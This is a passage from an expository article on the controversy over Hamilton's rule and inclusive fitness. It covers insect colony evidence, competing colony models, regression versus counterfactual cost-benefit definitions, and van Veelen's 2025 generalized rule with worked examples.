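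Insect colonies provide a further test because queens and workers differ in how closely they are related to the young. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. If she has mated once, her workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, so selection on workers favours investing more in females. Jerry Coyne, who signed the letter, writes in *New paper shows that Nowak et al. were wrong* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) that when a queen produces more males than is in the workers' genetic interest, the workers kill some of them.

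Workers in many species can also lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8, compared with 1/4 for a son of the queen. Relatedness to other workers' sons falls with each additional mate, reaching 1/4 at two, while relatedness to the queen's sons stays the same. With more than two mates, a worker is therefore more closely related to the queen's sons. Selection can then favour policing, in which workers destroy one another's eggs. Abbot and colleagues count the effect of relatedness on policing among the theory's successful predictions, supported by both comparisons and experiments.

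Nowak and colleagues were not persuaded. They knew of no study that had calculated inclusive fitness exactly for an animal population and then tested the result. Such a study would have to measure every term in the formula, including effects on competitors like those in the ring. They also said that population genetics could explain sex ratios without inclusive fitness, but Zimmer noted at the time that they neither showed how nor cited anyone who had.

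Their demand is reasonable for a test of the exact formula, but too strict for a test of whether relatedness matters. If workers' behaviour changes in the predicted direction as queens take more mates, relatedness is probably affecting selection, even if nobody has measured every term. But these successes cannot show that inclusive fitness is the right formalism. Abbot and colleagues themselves say it gives the same predictions as other methods, because it is based on population genetics.

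### Did monogamy come first?

Evidence about mating bears more directly on how colonies began. If a female mates with only one male in her life, her daughters are on average as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring. Helping can then evolve if a helper raises even slightly more siblings than the offspring it gives up. If the mother mates with two males who father equal numbers of daughters, her daughters' average relatedness to their siblings falls to 3/8, and a helper must raise more than four siblings for every three offspring it gives up.

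Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality*, reconstructed the mating habits of ancestral ants, bees and wasps. They identified eight independent origins of eusociality and inferred that the females mated once in all eight.

Nowak and colleagues objected in 2010 that the study had no comparable data on solitary relatives, whose females might also mate only once, perhaps because long mating trips expose them to predators. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015), which Nowak co-wrote, compares single mating with the unusual sex determination of ants, bees and wasps. All eight lineages also had this trait, but so do their solitary relatives, so it cannot explain why only some lineages became eusocial.

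This objection is serious, and Boomsma (2025) inadvertently strengthens it while defending the monogamy hypothesis in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*. He criticised a model in which helping evolves despite multiple mating, arguing that no study has found multiple mating to be more than a fringe phenomenon in several relevant groups of bees and wasps. If so, we should expect to find single mating in the ancestors of eusocial species whether or not it helped them become eusocial.

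Beyond that reconstruction, *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (2018) cites strong associations between monogamy and help for siblings in birds and mammals as well as insects. But in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, Nonacs (2011) found in a simulation that genes for helping often spread faster when females mated several times. Multiple mating lowered relatedness within a brood, but made it more likely that at least one of the young would become a helper.

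Field measurements can show which of these effects is likely to matter in a particular species. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025) combines a model with data on the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. In the model, helping can evolve even if females mate two or three times, as long as colonies are productive enough. At the productivity observed in this wasp, helping could have evolved only if females mated once. Monogamy therefore seems to make it easier for helping to evolve, and its importance depends on how much helpers achieve.

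### A colony model with and without relatedness

In 2010, Nowak and colleagues proposed their own explanation of eusociality. They argued that the main cause was a defensible nest near food. A mutation could then create a colony just by stopping some of the young from leaving.

The simplest version of their model has no sexual reproduction. A solitary female lays one surviving egg every two days and lives for ten days on average. A mutant gene makes each of her young stay as a worker with probability q. One worker makes no difference, but once there are two, the queen lays eight times as fast and her death rate falls to a tenth. With these numbers, the gene spreads if q is between about 0.36 and 0.9. If q is lower, too few colonies reach two workers, and if it is higher, colonies produce too few new queens.

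Nowak and colleagues concluded from their models that relatedness is a consequence of eusociality, not a cause, and that workers are like "robots" built by the queen rather than independent agents in conflict with her. They also concluded that eusociality is hard to evolve, since in their example even a sevenfold increase in egg-laying would not have been enough.

The first conclusion did not follow from the model. Every worker in it was a clone of the queen, so relatedness was always 1, and the model could not show what would happen if it were lower. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, therefore kept the equations and added a step in which each young insect, before deciding whether to help, stays with its mother with probability r and otherwise moves to a random nest. Because mother and young are clones, r is also the average relatedness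 between a young insect and the queen of the nest it ends up in.

The lower the relatedness (r), the more workers had to increase the queen's egg-laying rate for helping to evolve. At r = 0, helping did not evolve even when workers made the queen lay 1,000 times as fast. Relatedness therefore affected whether the gene for helping spread, not just how quickly.

Helping evolved more easily when the queen's genes, rather than their own, decided whether the young stayed. Lower relatedness made it easier still, because the young that gave up reproducing were then less likely to share her genes. At r = 1 the two forms of control gave the same result. The difference at lower relatedness is the conflict between queens and workers that inclusive fitness theory predicts, and it contradicts the idea that workers are just extensions of the queen.

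Liao and colleagues also found that the difficulty of evolving eusociality depended heavily on the assumption that a single worker provides no benefit. When they changed the original model, with r = 1, so that the first worker provided half the benefit of two, a threefold increase in egg-laying was enough, instead of an eightfold one.

Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, replied that the mixing was biologically implausible. When r is below 1/2, most of the young end up in other nests, but a review that Liao and colleagues had cited reported that, in three species, at most 15% of eggs were in other females' nests. They also said that the 2010 paper had asked a different question. Thousands of solitary species have the same relatedness between mothers and young, but few became eusocial, so something else must explain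 which ones did.

They are right that relatedness cannot explain differences between species that all have the same relatedness, but it can still be an important cause. Oxygen does not explain why one house burned down and its neighbour did not, but the house would not have burned without it. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, observed that the same reasoning would rule out every other cause in the model, since each stops explaining differences once it is held constant. The objection to the mixing counts against the model as a history of real insects, but Liao and colleagues were testing a general claim about what relatedness does.

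Nowak and Allen explained the result without using the word "relatedness". Mixing gives solitary mothers some helpers, while mothers with the gene for helping receive some young that will not help. This describes the mechanism well, but it also describes low relatedness, because helpers no longer mainly help carriers of the same gene.

They also argued that relatedness is not always necessary, because helping evolves at zero relatedness if the queen is in control. That is correct, and inclusive fitness theory predicts it, because the queen receives the benefit and unrelated workers bear the cost. They noted that their opponents had not supplied an inclusive fitness calculation for either model in which relatedness varied.

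This last criticism shows what the insect evidence could not decide. Liao and colleagues found that relatedness matters, and they did so with the kind of differential equations that Nowak and colleagues recommend. Their result therefore supports kin selection as a process, whether or not Hamilton's rule or inclusive fitness is general. Queller and colleagues wrote that their paper had not been about whether the methods are exactly mathematically equivalent, which they expected theorists to go on debating.

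## If the rule cannot fail, does it explain or predict anything?

The regression version of Hamilton's rule gives the right direction of selection whatever the pattern of fitnesses. Critics accept this but doubt its value, because B and C need not describe the behaviour's effects and because nobody can calculate them without already knowing whether the gene is spreading. Some of the rule's supporters, including the philosopher Jonathan Birch, largely accept both points and argue that the rule is useful for something else.

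### Traits that the regression mislabels

Biologists classify social behaviour by the signs of B and C. A behaviour is altruistic if both are positive, and mutually beneficial if B is positive and C is negative. It is selfish if both are negative, and spiteful if B is negative and C is positive.

Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, argue that these labels are unreliable because a regression finds only correlations. In their example, we know only who carries a gene, who interacts with whom and how many offspring each individual has. The regression gives B = 19/11, C = 3/11 and a relatedness of 7/15, so rB (0.81) exceeds C (0.27). Nothing in the data shows that the partners affected each other at all, and the gene may have spread by luck, yet the usual reading of this result is that the gene is spreading because it makes its bearers help their relatives.

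They then invent three traits for which the usual reading is wrong. A "hanger-on" seeks out partners that already have high fitness, and the interaction changes nobody's fitness. Suppose 100 animals form 50 pairs. Ten of the animals are hangers-on, and they average one offspring each. Their ten partners average two, and the other 80 animals average 0.875. The regression formula, a − Cp + Bq, matches all three averages exactly when a = 0.875, B = 1.125 and C = −0.125. On the usual reading, the positive B and negative C mean that hangers-on benefit both their partners and themselves. In fact the partners' high fitness caused the interaction, as when a bird joins the nest of a successful pair in the hope of inheriting it.

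A "jealous" animal attacks a partner that has high fitness. The attack reduces the victim's offspring from five to four and the attacker's from one to none. A "nurse" helps a partner that has low fitness. The help raises the partner's expected offspring from zero to 0.5 and reduces the nurse's from one to 0.5. If all the other animals have one offspring each, the regression gives the following results.

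| Trait | Real benefit to partner | B | Real cost to bearer | C | What the signs suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanger-on | 0 | 1.125 | 0 | −0.125 | Cooperation that benefits both |
| Jealous | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Costly cooperation |
| Nurse | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Spite |

The regression makes these errors because the animals chose their partners by fitness, not because of synergy. Adding terms to the formula would not help, since it already fits the average of every group perfectly. To discover that the animals chose partners this way, a biologist has to do an experiment or watch how partners meet.

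The examples refute the claim, which Allen and colleagues find in several earlier works, that the regression by itself identifies the causes of a change. They don't show that the labels are usually wrong, since the examples are artificial and nobody who saw a jealous animal attack its partner would call the attack cooperation.

### Measuring cost and benefit by a switch

The obvious alternative is to ask what would happen if an animal behaved differently. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, calls this the counterfactual method. The cost is the fitness an individual would lose by cooperating, if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. The benefit is the difference that cooperating would make to the other individual's fitness. He traces the method to Karlin and Matessi, who used it in 1983 to examine whether Hamilton's rule holds.

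This definition gives the real costs and benefits in the table, but it also allows the rule to fail, as in the synergy game described earlier. Animals have two offspring before any effects of cooperation, the cost, benefit and synergy are each one offspring, and relatedness is 1/4. Suppose that 75% of the animals cooperate and a randomly chosen non-cooperator switches to cooperating. Its partner cooperates with probability 0.5625. If the partner cooperates, the switching animal loses nothing, because synergy replaces the offspring it gives up. Otherwise it loses one offspring, so the expected cost is 0.4375. The partner gains one offspring, plus another if it is a cooperator, so the expected benefit is 1.5625.

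With these values rb is 0.39, which is less than c, so cooperation should decline. But cooperators average 2.625 offspring and non-cooperators 2.5625, so cooperation spreads. The cost and benefit here could change with the frequency of cooperation, as they can in the regression version, but that is evidently not enough to make the rule general. The regression version also needs least squares, which chooses values that match the outcome.

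Biologists would rarely see this kind of failure. In this game the rule is wrong only when between two-thirds and four-fifths of the animals cooperate, and the population soon leaves that range because cooperation spreads throughout it. Van Veelen shows that the same is true of many cases of positive synergy, but that with negative synergy a population can stay in a range where the rule fails. In one of his games, two non-cooperators have 2 offspring each and two cooperators have 3 each. In a mixed pair, the cooperator has 1.9 and its partner 4.9. If relatedness is 1/4, the population settles at about 13% cooperators. At that point rb is 0.68 and c is only 0.275, so according to the rule cooperation should still be spreading.

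If effects are additive, the rule never fails under the counterfactual definition. How often it fails in nature depends on how common different kinds of interaction are, which van Veelen leaves open.

He also points out that the regression definition can give more than one set of costs and benefits. Suppose that both siblings and cousins affect an animal's fitness. One biologist fits a formula that includes only siblings, and another includes cousins as well. They will usually find different costs, and different benefits from siblings, yet both formulas give the right direction of selection. The biologists could use statistical tests to choose between the formulas, but in some populations the tests would favour a formula with an interaction term, which no longer has the form rb > c. He concludes that the regression version cannot be both uniquely defined and fully general.

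### When do the regression terms have a causal meaning?

Okasha and Martens compare C with the result of the same imaginary experiment, in which a randomly chosen non-cooperator starts to cooperate and nothing else changes. When 80% of the animals in the synergy game cooperate, a non-cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 0.6. An animal that switched would therefore have 0.4 fewer offspring on average, whereas the regression gives C = 0.32.

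Both figures are averages of the same two costs, 0 with a cooperating partner and 1 without, but the weights differ. In the experiment, the cost with a cooperating partner has a weight of 60%, because 60% of non-cooperators have such a partner. In the regression, its weight is 68%, which does not match the share of animals with cooperating partners among non-cooperators, among cooperators (85%) or in the whole population (80%).

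The two measures agree if effects add up or if partners meet at random. They can also agree at one particular frequency if animals tend to avoid partners of their own type. Otherwise they differ, sometimes in sign. If synergy in this game added 1.5 offspring instead of one, an animal that adopted the behaviour would have 0.1 fewer offspring, but C would be −0.02, so the regression would classify the behaviour as beneficial to that animal.

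Okasha and Martens also consider a defence based on R. A. Fisher's 1941 argument about replacing one version of a gene with another. Fisher wanted to find the effect of a replacement in the actual population, with its existing pattern of mating. Making some animals cooperate also changes the pattern of pairing, but we could try to choose which animals to change so that the pattern stays the same.

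Fisher measured the pattern by a ratio, λ. For pairs of animals, λ is the square of half the share of mixed pairs, divided by the product of the shares of the two kinds of matched pair. It equals one with random pairing and is about 0.26 in the population with 80% cooperators. When a few animals switch, λ stays constant only if 68% of them have cooperating partners. This is exactly the weight the regression uses, so the average cost to these animals is 0.32. C therefore does measure the effect of an intervention, though a peculiar one.

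This defence is weakest in choosing to hold λ constant, since relatedness, r, also measures the pattern of pairing. If r is held constant instead, 72.5% of the animals that switch must have cooperating partners, and the average cost is 0.275. Fisher gave no independent reason for preferring λ, so Okasha and Martens do not regard the defence as conclusive, and they think the critics and defenders are both partly right. For most purposes the critics seem to have the stronger case, because a biologist who asks what a behaviour costs usually wants to know what an animal would lose by adopting it.

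### The rule as a way of sorting explanations

Birch agrees that the regression version does not explain a change by itself. He compares it to saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. The state results add up to the national result, but they don't predict or cause it. Similarly, r, B and C add up to the change in a gene's frequency, but to explain that change, a biologist must also say why r, B and C have those values. Relatedness may be positive because animals recognise their kin, because the young settle near their parents or, in microbes, because genes move between cells. The reason can affect whether cooperation lasts.

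He nevertheless thinks the rule is valuable as an "organizing framework" for comparing more detailed explanations. If a trait is spreading, the explanation must involve benefits to relatives, benefits to the bearer, both, or something other than selection, such as migration or chance. If a biologist knows that a spreading trait reduces its bearer's lifetime number of offspring, the rule implies that either relatives benefit or a process other than selection is responsible.

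Birch argues that the hanger-on does not undermine this use of the rule. The trait has no effect on fitness, so rB equals C, which correctly implies that selection is not spreading it. In the invented population, no hanger-on has a hanger-on as a partner, but one in nine of the other animals does. This makes r −1/9 and rB −0.125, which equals C, in agreement with Birch's argument.

This reply defends the total better than the parts. The regression splits an effect of zero into a direct benefit of 0.125 and an equal loss through partners, neither of which exists. A framework that sorts explanations by their parts is useful only if the parts are right, so a biologist has to find out how partners meet before relying on it.

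Birch thinks critics should look for a more useful way to divide up the change in gene frequency, rather than for counterexamples. One rival is multilevel selection theory, which divides selection into a part within groups and a part between them. Birch notes that Price's version needs a population with distinct groups, whereas Hamilton's rule does not. But in LSE's *Where does altruism come from* (2015), he writes that both approaches can calculate changes in gene frequency accurately while giving different pictures of the causes. The accuracy of a division is therefore not evidence that it represents the causes correctly.

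### Why the regression version cannot predict

Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017), in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions*, argue that B and C depend on the very change that they are supposed to predict. The two equations used earlier to find B and C for a population of pairs make this clear. Let S be the average number of extra offspring that animals with the gene have, compared with animals without it. Let T be the average number of extra offspring that animals have if their partner carries the gene, compared with animals whose partner does not. Least squares requires that

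rB − C = S

B − rC = T

and the solution is

B = (T − rS) / (1 − r²) and C = (rT − S) / (1 − r²)

The formulas for B and C both contain S, and the gene spreads exactly when S is positive. Anyone who can calculate B and C therefore already knows whether the gene spreads. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the rule in this form can "predict" only data that have already been given, and that no experiment can test it.

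Values from one generation may also fail to predict what happens in another. In the synergy game, someone using B and C from a population with 50% cooperators would wrongly predict that cooperation declines at 80%. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment on *E. coli* bacteria that cooperate to resist an antibiotic. The experimenters concluded that measuring B, C and r would not let them predict the effects of changing the population's structure or the bacteria's biochemistry.

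Some supporters describe the rule as predictive. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) states that the regression version "always correctly predicts the direction of evolutionary change". This is true only if predicting includes calculating a result from data that already contain it.

Birch accepts the objection and recommends the weak-selection version for predictions. Hamilton seems to have taken a similar approach. According to Frank, Hamilton preferred to analyse complex problems with population genetics and then interpret the results using r, B and C. He never used the rule to calculate how much of a trait selection would favour, and wrote that looking for regression coefficients might not be the best way to analyse a particular model.

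The payoff version can make predictions because researchers can fix b and c before they know the outcome. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) reports such an experiment, using robots with evolving genomes. The experiment violated several of the usual assumptions, including weak selection, though costs and benefits were still additive. Hamilton's original rule predicted the outcomes accurately throughout. This success is informative because the rule could have failed if synergy had been strong enough.

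### What did the field studies test?

*Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke, 2014) reviewed studies that had measured relatedness, benefit and cost in natural populations, including 12 explicit tests of the rule. The behaviours studied included helping in white-fronted bee-eaters, joint courtship in wild turkeys, cannibalism in tiger salamanders and shared nesting in wasps and bees.

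van Veelen describes the usual method. The researchers choose a behaviour that is already present, and therefore presumably favoured by selection. They estimate its costs and benefits with a linear regression, estimate relatedness, and decide that the rule holds if rb is greater than c.

He argues that this procedure tests neither definition. Under the regression definition, no result could count against the rule. If rb were less than c, that would only mean that animals with the trait had fewer offspring in that sample. The researchers also could not do a proper significance test, because they would need to know what results to expect if the rule were false. Under the counterfactual definition, the rule can fail, but only if effects are not additive, and a linear regression leaves out the terms that would reveal this. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen therefore calls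 the question of whether the rule holds "ill-posed" and proposes that biologists ask how fitness depends on behaviour in each species.

Four of the 12 tests nevertheless found apparent violations. van Veelen thinks the main reason may be how the researchers estimated relatedness. The rule is certain to hold only if r is calculated from the same scores as B and C. An estimate from DNA also reflects genes that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and in a small sample it can be quite different from that r. In the synergy game with 80% cooperators, B is 1.68, C is 0.32 and r is 0.25. If a DNA sample gave a relatedness of 0.15, rB would appear to be 0.25, which is below C, and a biologist would report a violation even though the rule holds.

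In his reply to the referees of *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen blames theorists for this "waste of research time, attention and money". That seems too harsh a judgment of the measurements, though perhaps not of the tests. It is worth knowing how many offspring a helper loses and how many its relatives gain, even if those numbers cannot confirm or refute the rule.

Van Veelen says that for a proper test, researchers would have to use the counterfactual definition and a statistical model that allows for synergy. He suggests looking for species in which cooperators and non-cooperators coexist, since coexistence can be a sign of negative synergy. The closest attempt he found was a 2010 experiment by Smith, Van Dyken and Zee on spore formation in the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. They measured fitness in different mixtures of cooperators and non-cooperators and fitted a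 non-linear model. But they chose the mixtures themselves, so the experiment did not show which mixtures occur in nature.

Biologists more often test the theory indirectly, by checking whether cooperation varies with relatedness, as in the studies of policing and monogamy described earlier. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (2014) notes that birds and mammals that help raise others' young generally do so within family groups. A referee of *The general version of Hamilton's rule* observed that such comparisons cannot distinguish additive effects from synergy, but do test the core idea of kin selection.

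The synergy game shows why the indirect prediction can survive when effects do not add up. Cooperators average 1 + 2[r + (1 − r)f] offspring, where f is the share of animals that cooperate, and non-cooperators average 2 + (1 − r)f. The two are equal when

f = (1 − 2r) / (1 − r)

This tipping point is 2/3 when relatedness is 1/4, 1/3 when it is 0.4, and zero when it is 1/2. Higher relatedness therefore makes it easier for cooperation to spread, and we can work this out from the payoffs in advance. Van Veelen agrees that more relatedness means more cooperation in a wide range of circumstances, though he finds the prediction "a bit unambitious". When the prediction succeeds, it is evidence for kin selection, but not for the regression version in particular, because it comes from a model of the payoffs and the pairing.

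### Are the defenders doing statistics?

Defenders of the regression version have answered some of these complaints. Statisticians usually fit a formula to a sample to learn about the process that produced it. Gardner, West and Wild wrote in 2011 that it is a mistake to assume the theorist is doing this, and suggested thinking of "Mother Nature" as the statistician. Rousset similarly wrote that his derivation involved neither data nor inferences. On this view, the theorist is dividing up a change that is already known, so questions about sample size and statistical significance do not arise.

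Rousset also denied that the regression is misspecified (that it leaves out terms present in the real process), arguing that its residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with its predictors. In his reply to the referees of *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen answers that least squares guarantees this for any formula, so no formula could fail Rousset's test. In the synergy game, the residuals are correlated with pq, the term that the formula leaves out, because pairs of cooperators have more offspring than the formula gives.

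He points out that if we also left out the partner's gene and regressed fitness only on an animal's own gene, the slope would still give the right direction of selection and the residuals would still be uncorrelated with the predictor. Yet nobody would recommend this formula for a social trait, because it ignores the partner's effect. He applies the same reasoning to a formula that ignores synergy.

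This argument is persuasive. If a formula with one gene score and a formula with two both get the direction right, the defenders need some other reason to prefer the second. One good reason is that it separates an animal's own influence from its partner's, but adding an interaction term would separate the influences further. Van Veelen adds that statisticians can prove that, under certain conditions, least squares gives the most precise estimate of its kind. There is no such proof of what a modeller gains by replacing a known fitness formula with a simpler one that does not match it.

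### Is the Price equation useful?

Van Veelen had been making a similar objection to the Price equation since 2005. He asked whether it helped researchers derive predictions from a model or draw conclusions from data, and found that it did neither as they were using it. In 2012 he and three colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent, which is always true but does not tell anyone how to win. He discussed misspecification again in a 2020 paper.

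Frank agreed in 2012 that the Price equation is a tautology. He had called it one in 1995, when he also wrote that it solves no problem that other methods cannot. But much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different ways, and some ways make calculations easier or bring out connections that were hard to see. His example was analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in data into components. The Price equation is likewise a tool, and it suits some problems better than others.

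The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. For example, both accept that following a population over several generations requires a model as well as the equation. Frank complained that van Veelen and his colleagues had presented this point as a correction to his 1995 paper, which had already made it.

They differ more seriously over the word "covariance". In probability theory, a covariance is a property of a random process, but the term in the Price equation describes one actual change in one population. In his reply to the referees, van Veelen gives the example of two versions of a functionless piece of DNA, each with a frequency of 50%. In a small population, one version may well leave more copies by luck. Its covariance with fitness is then positive, and anyone who reads that term as the effect of selection will conclude that selection favoured it.

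Frank answered the complaint about covariance by saying that the equation describes whole populations, whereas statisticians often have only a sample. This distinction is correct, but it does not resolve the example, because luck affects whole populations too. A theorist can remove the luck by replacing each animal's actual number of offspring with its expected number, but this requires a model of what determines fitness, which the Price equation does not provide.

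Van Veelen also observes that the Price equation does the least harm in papers whose results would be the same without it. A method can still be useful if it helps someone find a result that others later reach without it. Hamilton used the equation to arrive at the statistical definition of relatedness, and van Veelen's own 2025 repair of the rule starts from a version of the equation.

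## Does a family of rules settle the question?

Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, proposed his repair in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, published in the journal *eLife* in September 2025. He accepts that the regression version of the rule always gives the right direction of selection, but shows that countless other rules do too, so this is no reason to prefer the classical one. Each rule belongs to a different formula for how behaviour affects fitness. He argues that biologists should use the rule whose formula matches the trait they are studying.

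### One proof, many rules

The proof of the regression version started from a regression of fitness on an animal's own gene score, p, and its partner's, q. The only fact it used about the fit was that the residual, e, is uncorrelated with p. Least squares guarantees this for any formula that contains a constant and a term in p.

A theorist can therefore add any other terms to the formula, and the proof still works. Let ŵ be the fitness that the fitted formula gives an animal. Then Cov(w,p) equals Cov(ŵ,p) and, if the transmission term is zero,

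W × Δf = Cov(ŵ,p)

Van Veelen calls this the Generalized Price equation. Writing out ŵ term by term turns it into a rule. Suppose that the terms are products of powers of the two scores, such as q, pq or q². A term pᵏqˡ with coefficient bₖₗ contributes bₖₗ × Cov(p, pᵏqˡ) to the change. Dividing by Var(p) gives each term its own kind of relatedness:

rₖₗ = Cov(p, pᵏqˡ) / Var(p)

The gene's frequency then rises exactly when

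sum of all rₖₗbₖₗ > c

Here −c is the coefficient of p, and the sum covers every other term except the constant. If q is the only term in the sum, its rₖₗ is ordinary relatedness and the condition is the classical rule.

Queller had already noticed how freely the terms can be chosen. In *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind* (2011), he regressed fitness on an animal's own genes and the phase of the moon. This gives a correct condition for the genes to spread, which includes a "moony relatedness" between genes and moon, but nobody would use it because the moon probably has no effect on the animal's fitness. Queller concluded that biologists include the partner's genes because they help to explain why a gene is associated with fitness. Van Veelen uses the same freedom to argue, more harshly, that defenders of the classical rule have been relying on a property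 that even useless rules have.

### Three models and three rules

His main illustration uses a gene that an animal either has or lacks. He considers three formulas for fitness, each with its own rule.

| Model | Fitness | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social trait | a − cp | 0 > c |
| Social trait with additive effects | a − cp + bq | rb > c |
| Social trait with synergy | a − cp + bq + dpq | rb + r₁₁d > c |

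Each formula is a special case of the one below it. If d is zero, the third formula becomes the classical one, and if b is also zero, it becomes the first. Three formulas are enough for pairs of animals and a gene of this kind. An animal and its partner can make only four combinations, and the third formula has four coefficients, so it can match any four average fitnesses exactly.

The third rule is the one Queller published in 1985, in the case where the gene fully determines the behaviour. He showed in 2011 that b, c and d can describe any game with two players and two strategies. He also gave d a biological meaning, as a benefit or harm that animals with a trait confer only on others with the same trait. For example, a predator that eats a brightly coloured, bad-tasting insect may learn to avoid bright insects, which protects other bright insects but not dull ones. Queller calls selection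 through such effects "kind selection", to distinguish it from kin selection.

The new coefficient r₁₁ is easy to interpret when the gene is either present or absent. It is the probability that a cooperator's partner also cooperates, which is r + (1 − r)f. In the synergy game used in earlier sections, b, c and d are each one offspring and r is 1/4. Queller's rule then gives:

- at 50% cooperation, 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875, which is less than the cost of 1, so cooperation declines
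- at 80% cooperation, 0.25 + 0.85 = 1.10, which is more than 1, so cooperation spreads

Both answers are right, and b, c and d are the same in each. Fitting all three formulas to the same two populations shows how the rules differ.

| Rule | Coefficients at 50% cooperation | Coefficients at 80% cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social | C = 0.125 | C = −0.10 |
| Classical | B = 1.50, C = 0.50 | B = 1.68, C = 0.32 |
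| Queller's | b = 1, c = 1, d = 1 | b = 1, c = 1, d = 1 |

Every rule in the table correctly gives a decline at 50% and an increase at 80%. Taken literally, the non-social rule implies that cooperating harms a cooperator in the first population and benefits it in the second, without affecting anyone else. The classical rule's B and C also change between the populations because that rule leaves out synergy, which van Veelen likens to leaving out the partner.

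Queller's rule can also describe stable mixtures. In the Hawk–Dove game, which Queller uses as an example, two animals contest a resource worth V offspring. Two doves share it, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. If two hawks fight, one gets the resource and the other loses I offspring through injury. Compared with being a dove, being a hawk adds V/2 to an animal's own fitness and takes V/2 from its partner. If both are hawks, each loses a further I/2 on average. So c = −V/2, b = −V/2 and d = −I/2, and Queller's rule says that hawks spread as long as

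r₁₁ < (1 − r)V / I

Suppose V is 2 and I is 4. Among unrelated animals, r₁₁ is the share of hawks, so hawks spread until they make up half the population. If relatedness is 1/4, they stop at one sixth. With fixed values of r, b and c, the classical rule favours the same type at every frequency, so it cannot produce a mixture like this.

The family also includes rules for traits that are not social. Suppose an animal can have zero, one or two copies of a gene, giving it a score p of 0, 1/2 or 1, and its fitness is a + p − p². Animals with one copy do best. Under the corresponding rule, if mating is random, the gene spreads when its frequency is below one half. Van Veelen is therefore applying the same standard to ordinary genetics as to social behaviour. One of the paper's referees wondered why biologists had never argued as fiercely about genes that interact within a single individual.

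### A slope of 0.984 where the true coefficient is zero

To show what happens when a formula leaves out a term, van Veelen generated two artificial datasets for a non-social trait. Each parent had a score, p, for how many of a set of genes it carried, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 2,500 parents at each score. The expected number of offspring was 1 + p in one dataset and 1 + p² in the other, with random variation around these values. He then fitted a straight line and a curve with a p² term to each dataset.

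| True formula | Fitted formula | Coefficient of p | Coefficient of p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + p | Straight line | 0.982 (true value 1) | – |
| 1 + p | Curve | 0.998 (true value 1) | −0.016 (true value 0) |
| 1 + p² | Straight line | 0.984 (true value 0) | – |
| 1 + p² | Curve | 0.040 (true value 0) | 0.944 (true value 1) |

Including an unnecessary term did little harm, because its coefficient came out close to zero. Leaving out a necessary one did more harm. The straight line had almost the same slope in both datasets, even though only p² affected fitness in the second, so a biologist who looked only at the slopes could not tell the two processes apart.

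The Price equation was exact in all four cases. For the second dataset, the variance of p is 0.1, so the straight line gives 0.984 × 0.1, or 0.0984, for the change in the average score multiplied by average fitness. The curve gives the same total, with 0.0040 from the term in p and 0.0944 from the term in p². Both results match the actual value.

The comparison with zero makes the straight line look worse than it is. The true curve is flat at p = 0 and gets steeper until it has a slope of 2 at p = 1, so 0.984 is close to its average slope. Someone following R. A. Fisher could reasonably call this the average effect of the genes. But the average depends on which individuals are in the population. In an example from the appendix to *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, expected fitness is 2p² and the possible scores are 0, 1/2 and 1. The line has a slope of 1 if everyone has a score of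 0 or 1/2, and a slope of 3 if everyone has a score of 1/2 or 1, even though the effect of the genes is the same in both populations.

### Misspecification and dynamic insufficiency

Van Veelen bases his test for choosing a rule on this dependence on the population. The quantities a rule treats as constants should stay constant when the composition of the population changes. In the synergy game, b, c and d pass this test, but B and C fail. The coefficient r₁₁ rises from 0.625 to 0.85, but it is allowed to change because it describes who interacts with whom. A rule that passes keeps the effects of the behaviour separate from the state of the population.

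Van Veelen attributes the shifts in B and C to misspecification, in this case the missing pq term. Misspecification can also produce unexplained error. The synergy game involves no chance, yet the classical formula leaves errors that adding the pq term removes.

Other biologists have often described such drift in B and C as "dynamic insufficiency". A model is dynamically sufficient if it contains everything needed to calculate one generation after another. Van Veelen argues that dynamic insufficiency is a separate problem from the drift, and the synergy game supports him. Its payoffs and relatedness are fixed, so we can calculate as many generations as we like, but B and C still change. Conversely, if effects are additive, b and c stay constant, but we cannot calculate relatedness in the next generation from a model that does not specify how the offspring will pair up.

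Theorists have to change the fitness formula to correct misspecification, whereas correcting dynamic insufficiency requires an added assumption about something else, such as pairing. Biologists who treat changing coefficients as an unavoidable limitation of the Price equation may miss a sign that they have chosen the wrong formula.

### What the referees disputed

*eLife* labelled *The general version of Hamilton's rule* a "landmark", but the three referees, whose reports it published with the paper, disagreed about what the paper had achieved.

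The first thought it might be "a big step towards reconciliation", because one of the harshest critics of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it. Van Veelen welcomed this but denied that he had changed sides. He pointed to earlier papers where he had repaired a gap in Hamilton's 1964 argument and worked out when the classical rule holds. In the AlphaGalileo press release *The science of sacrifice*, he said that both sides "were partly right".

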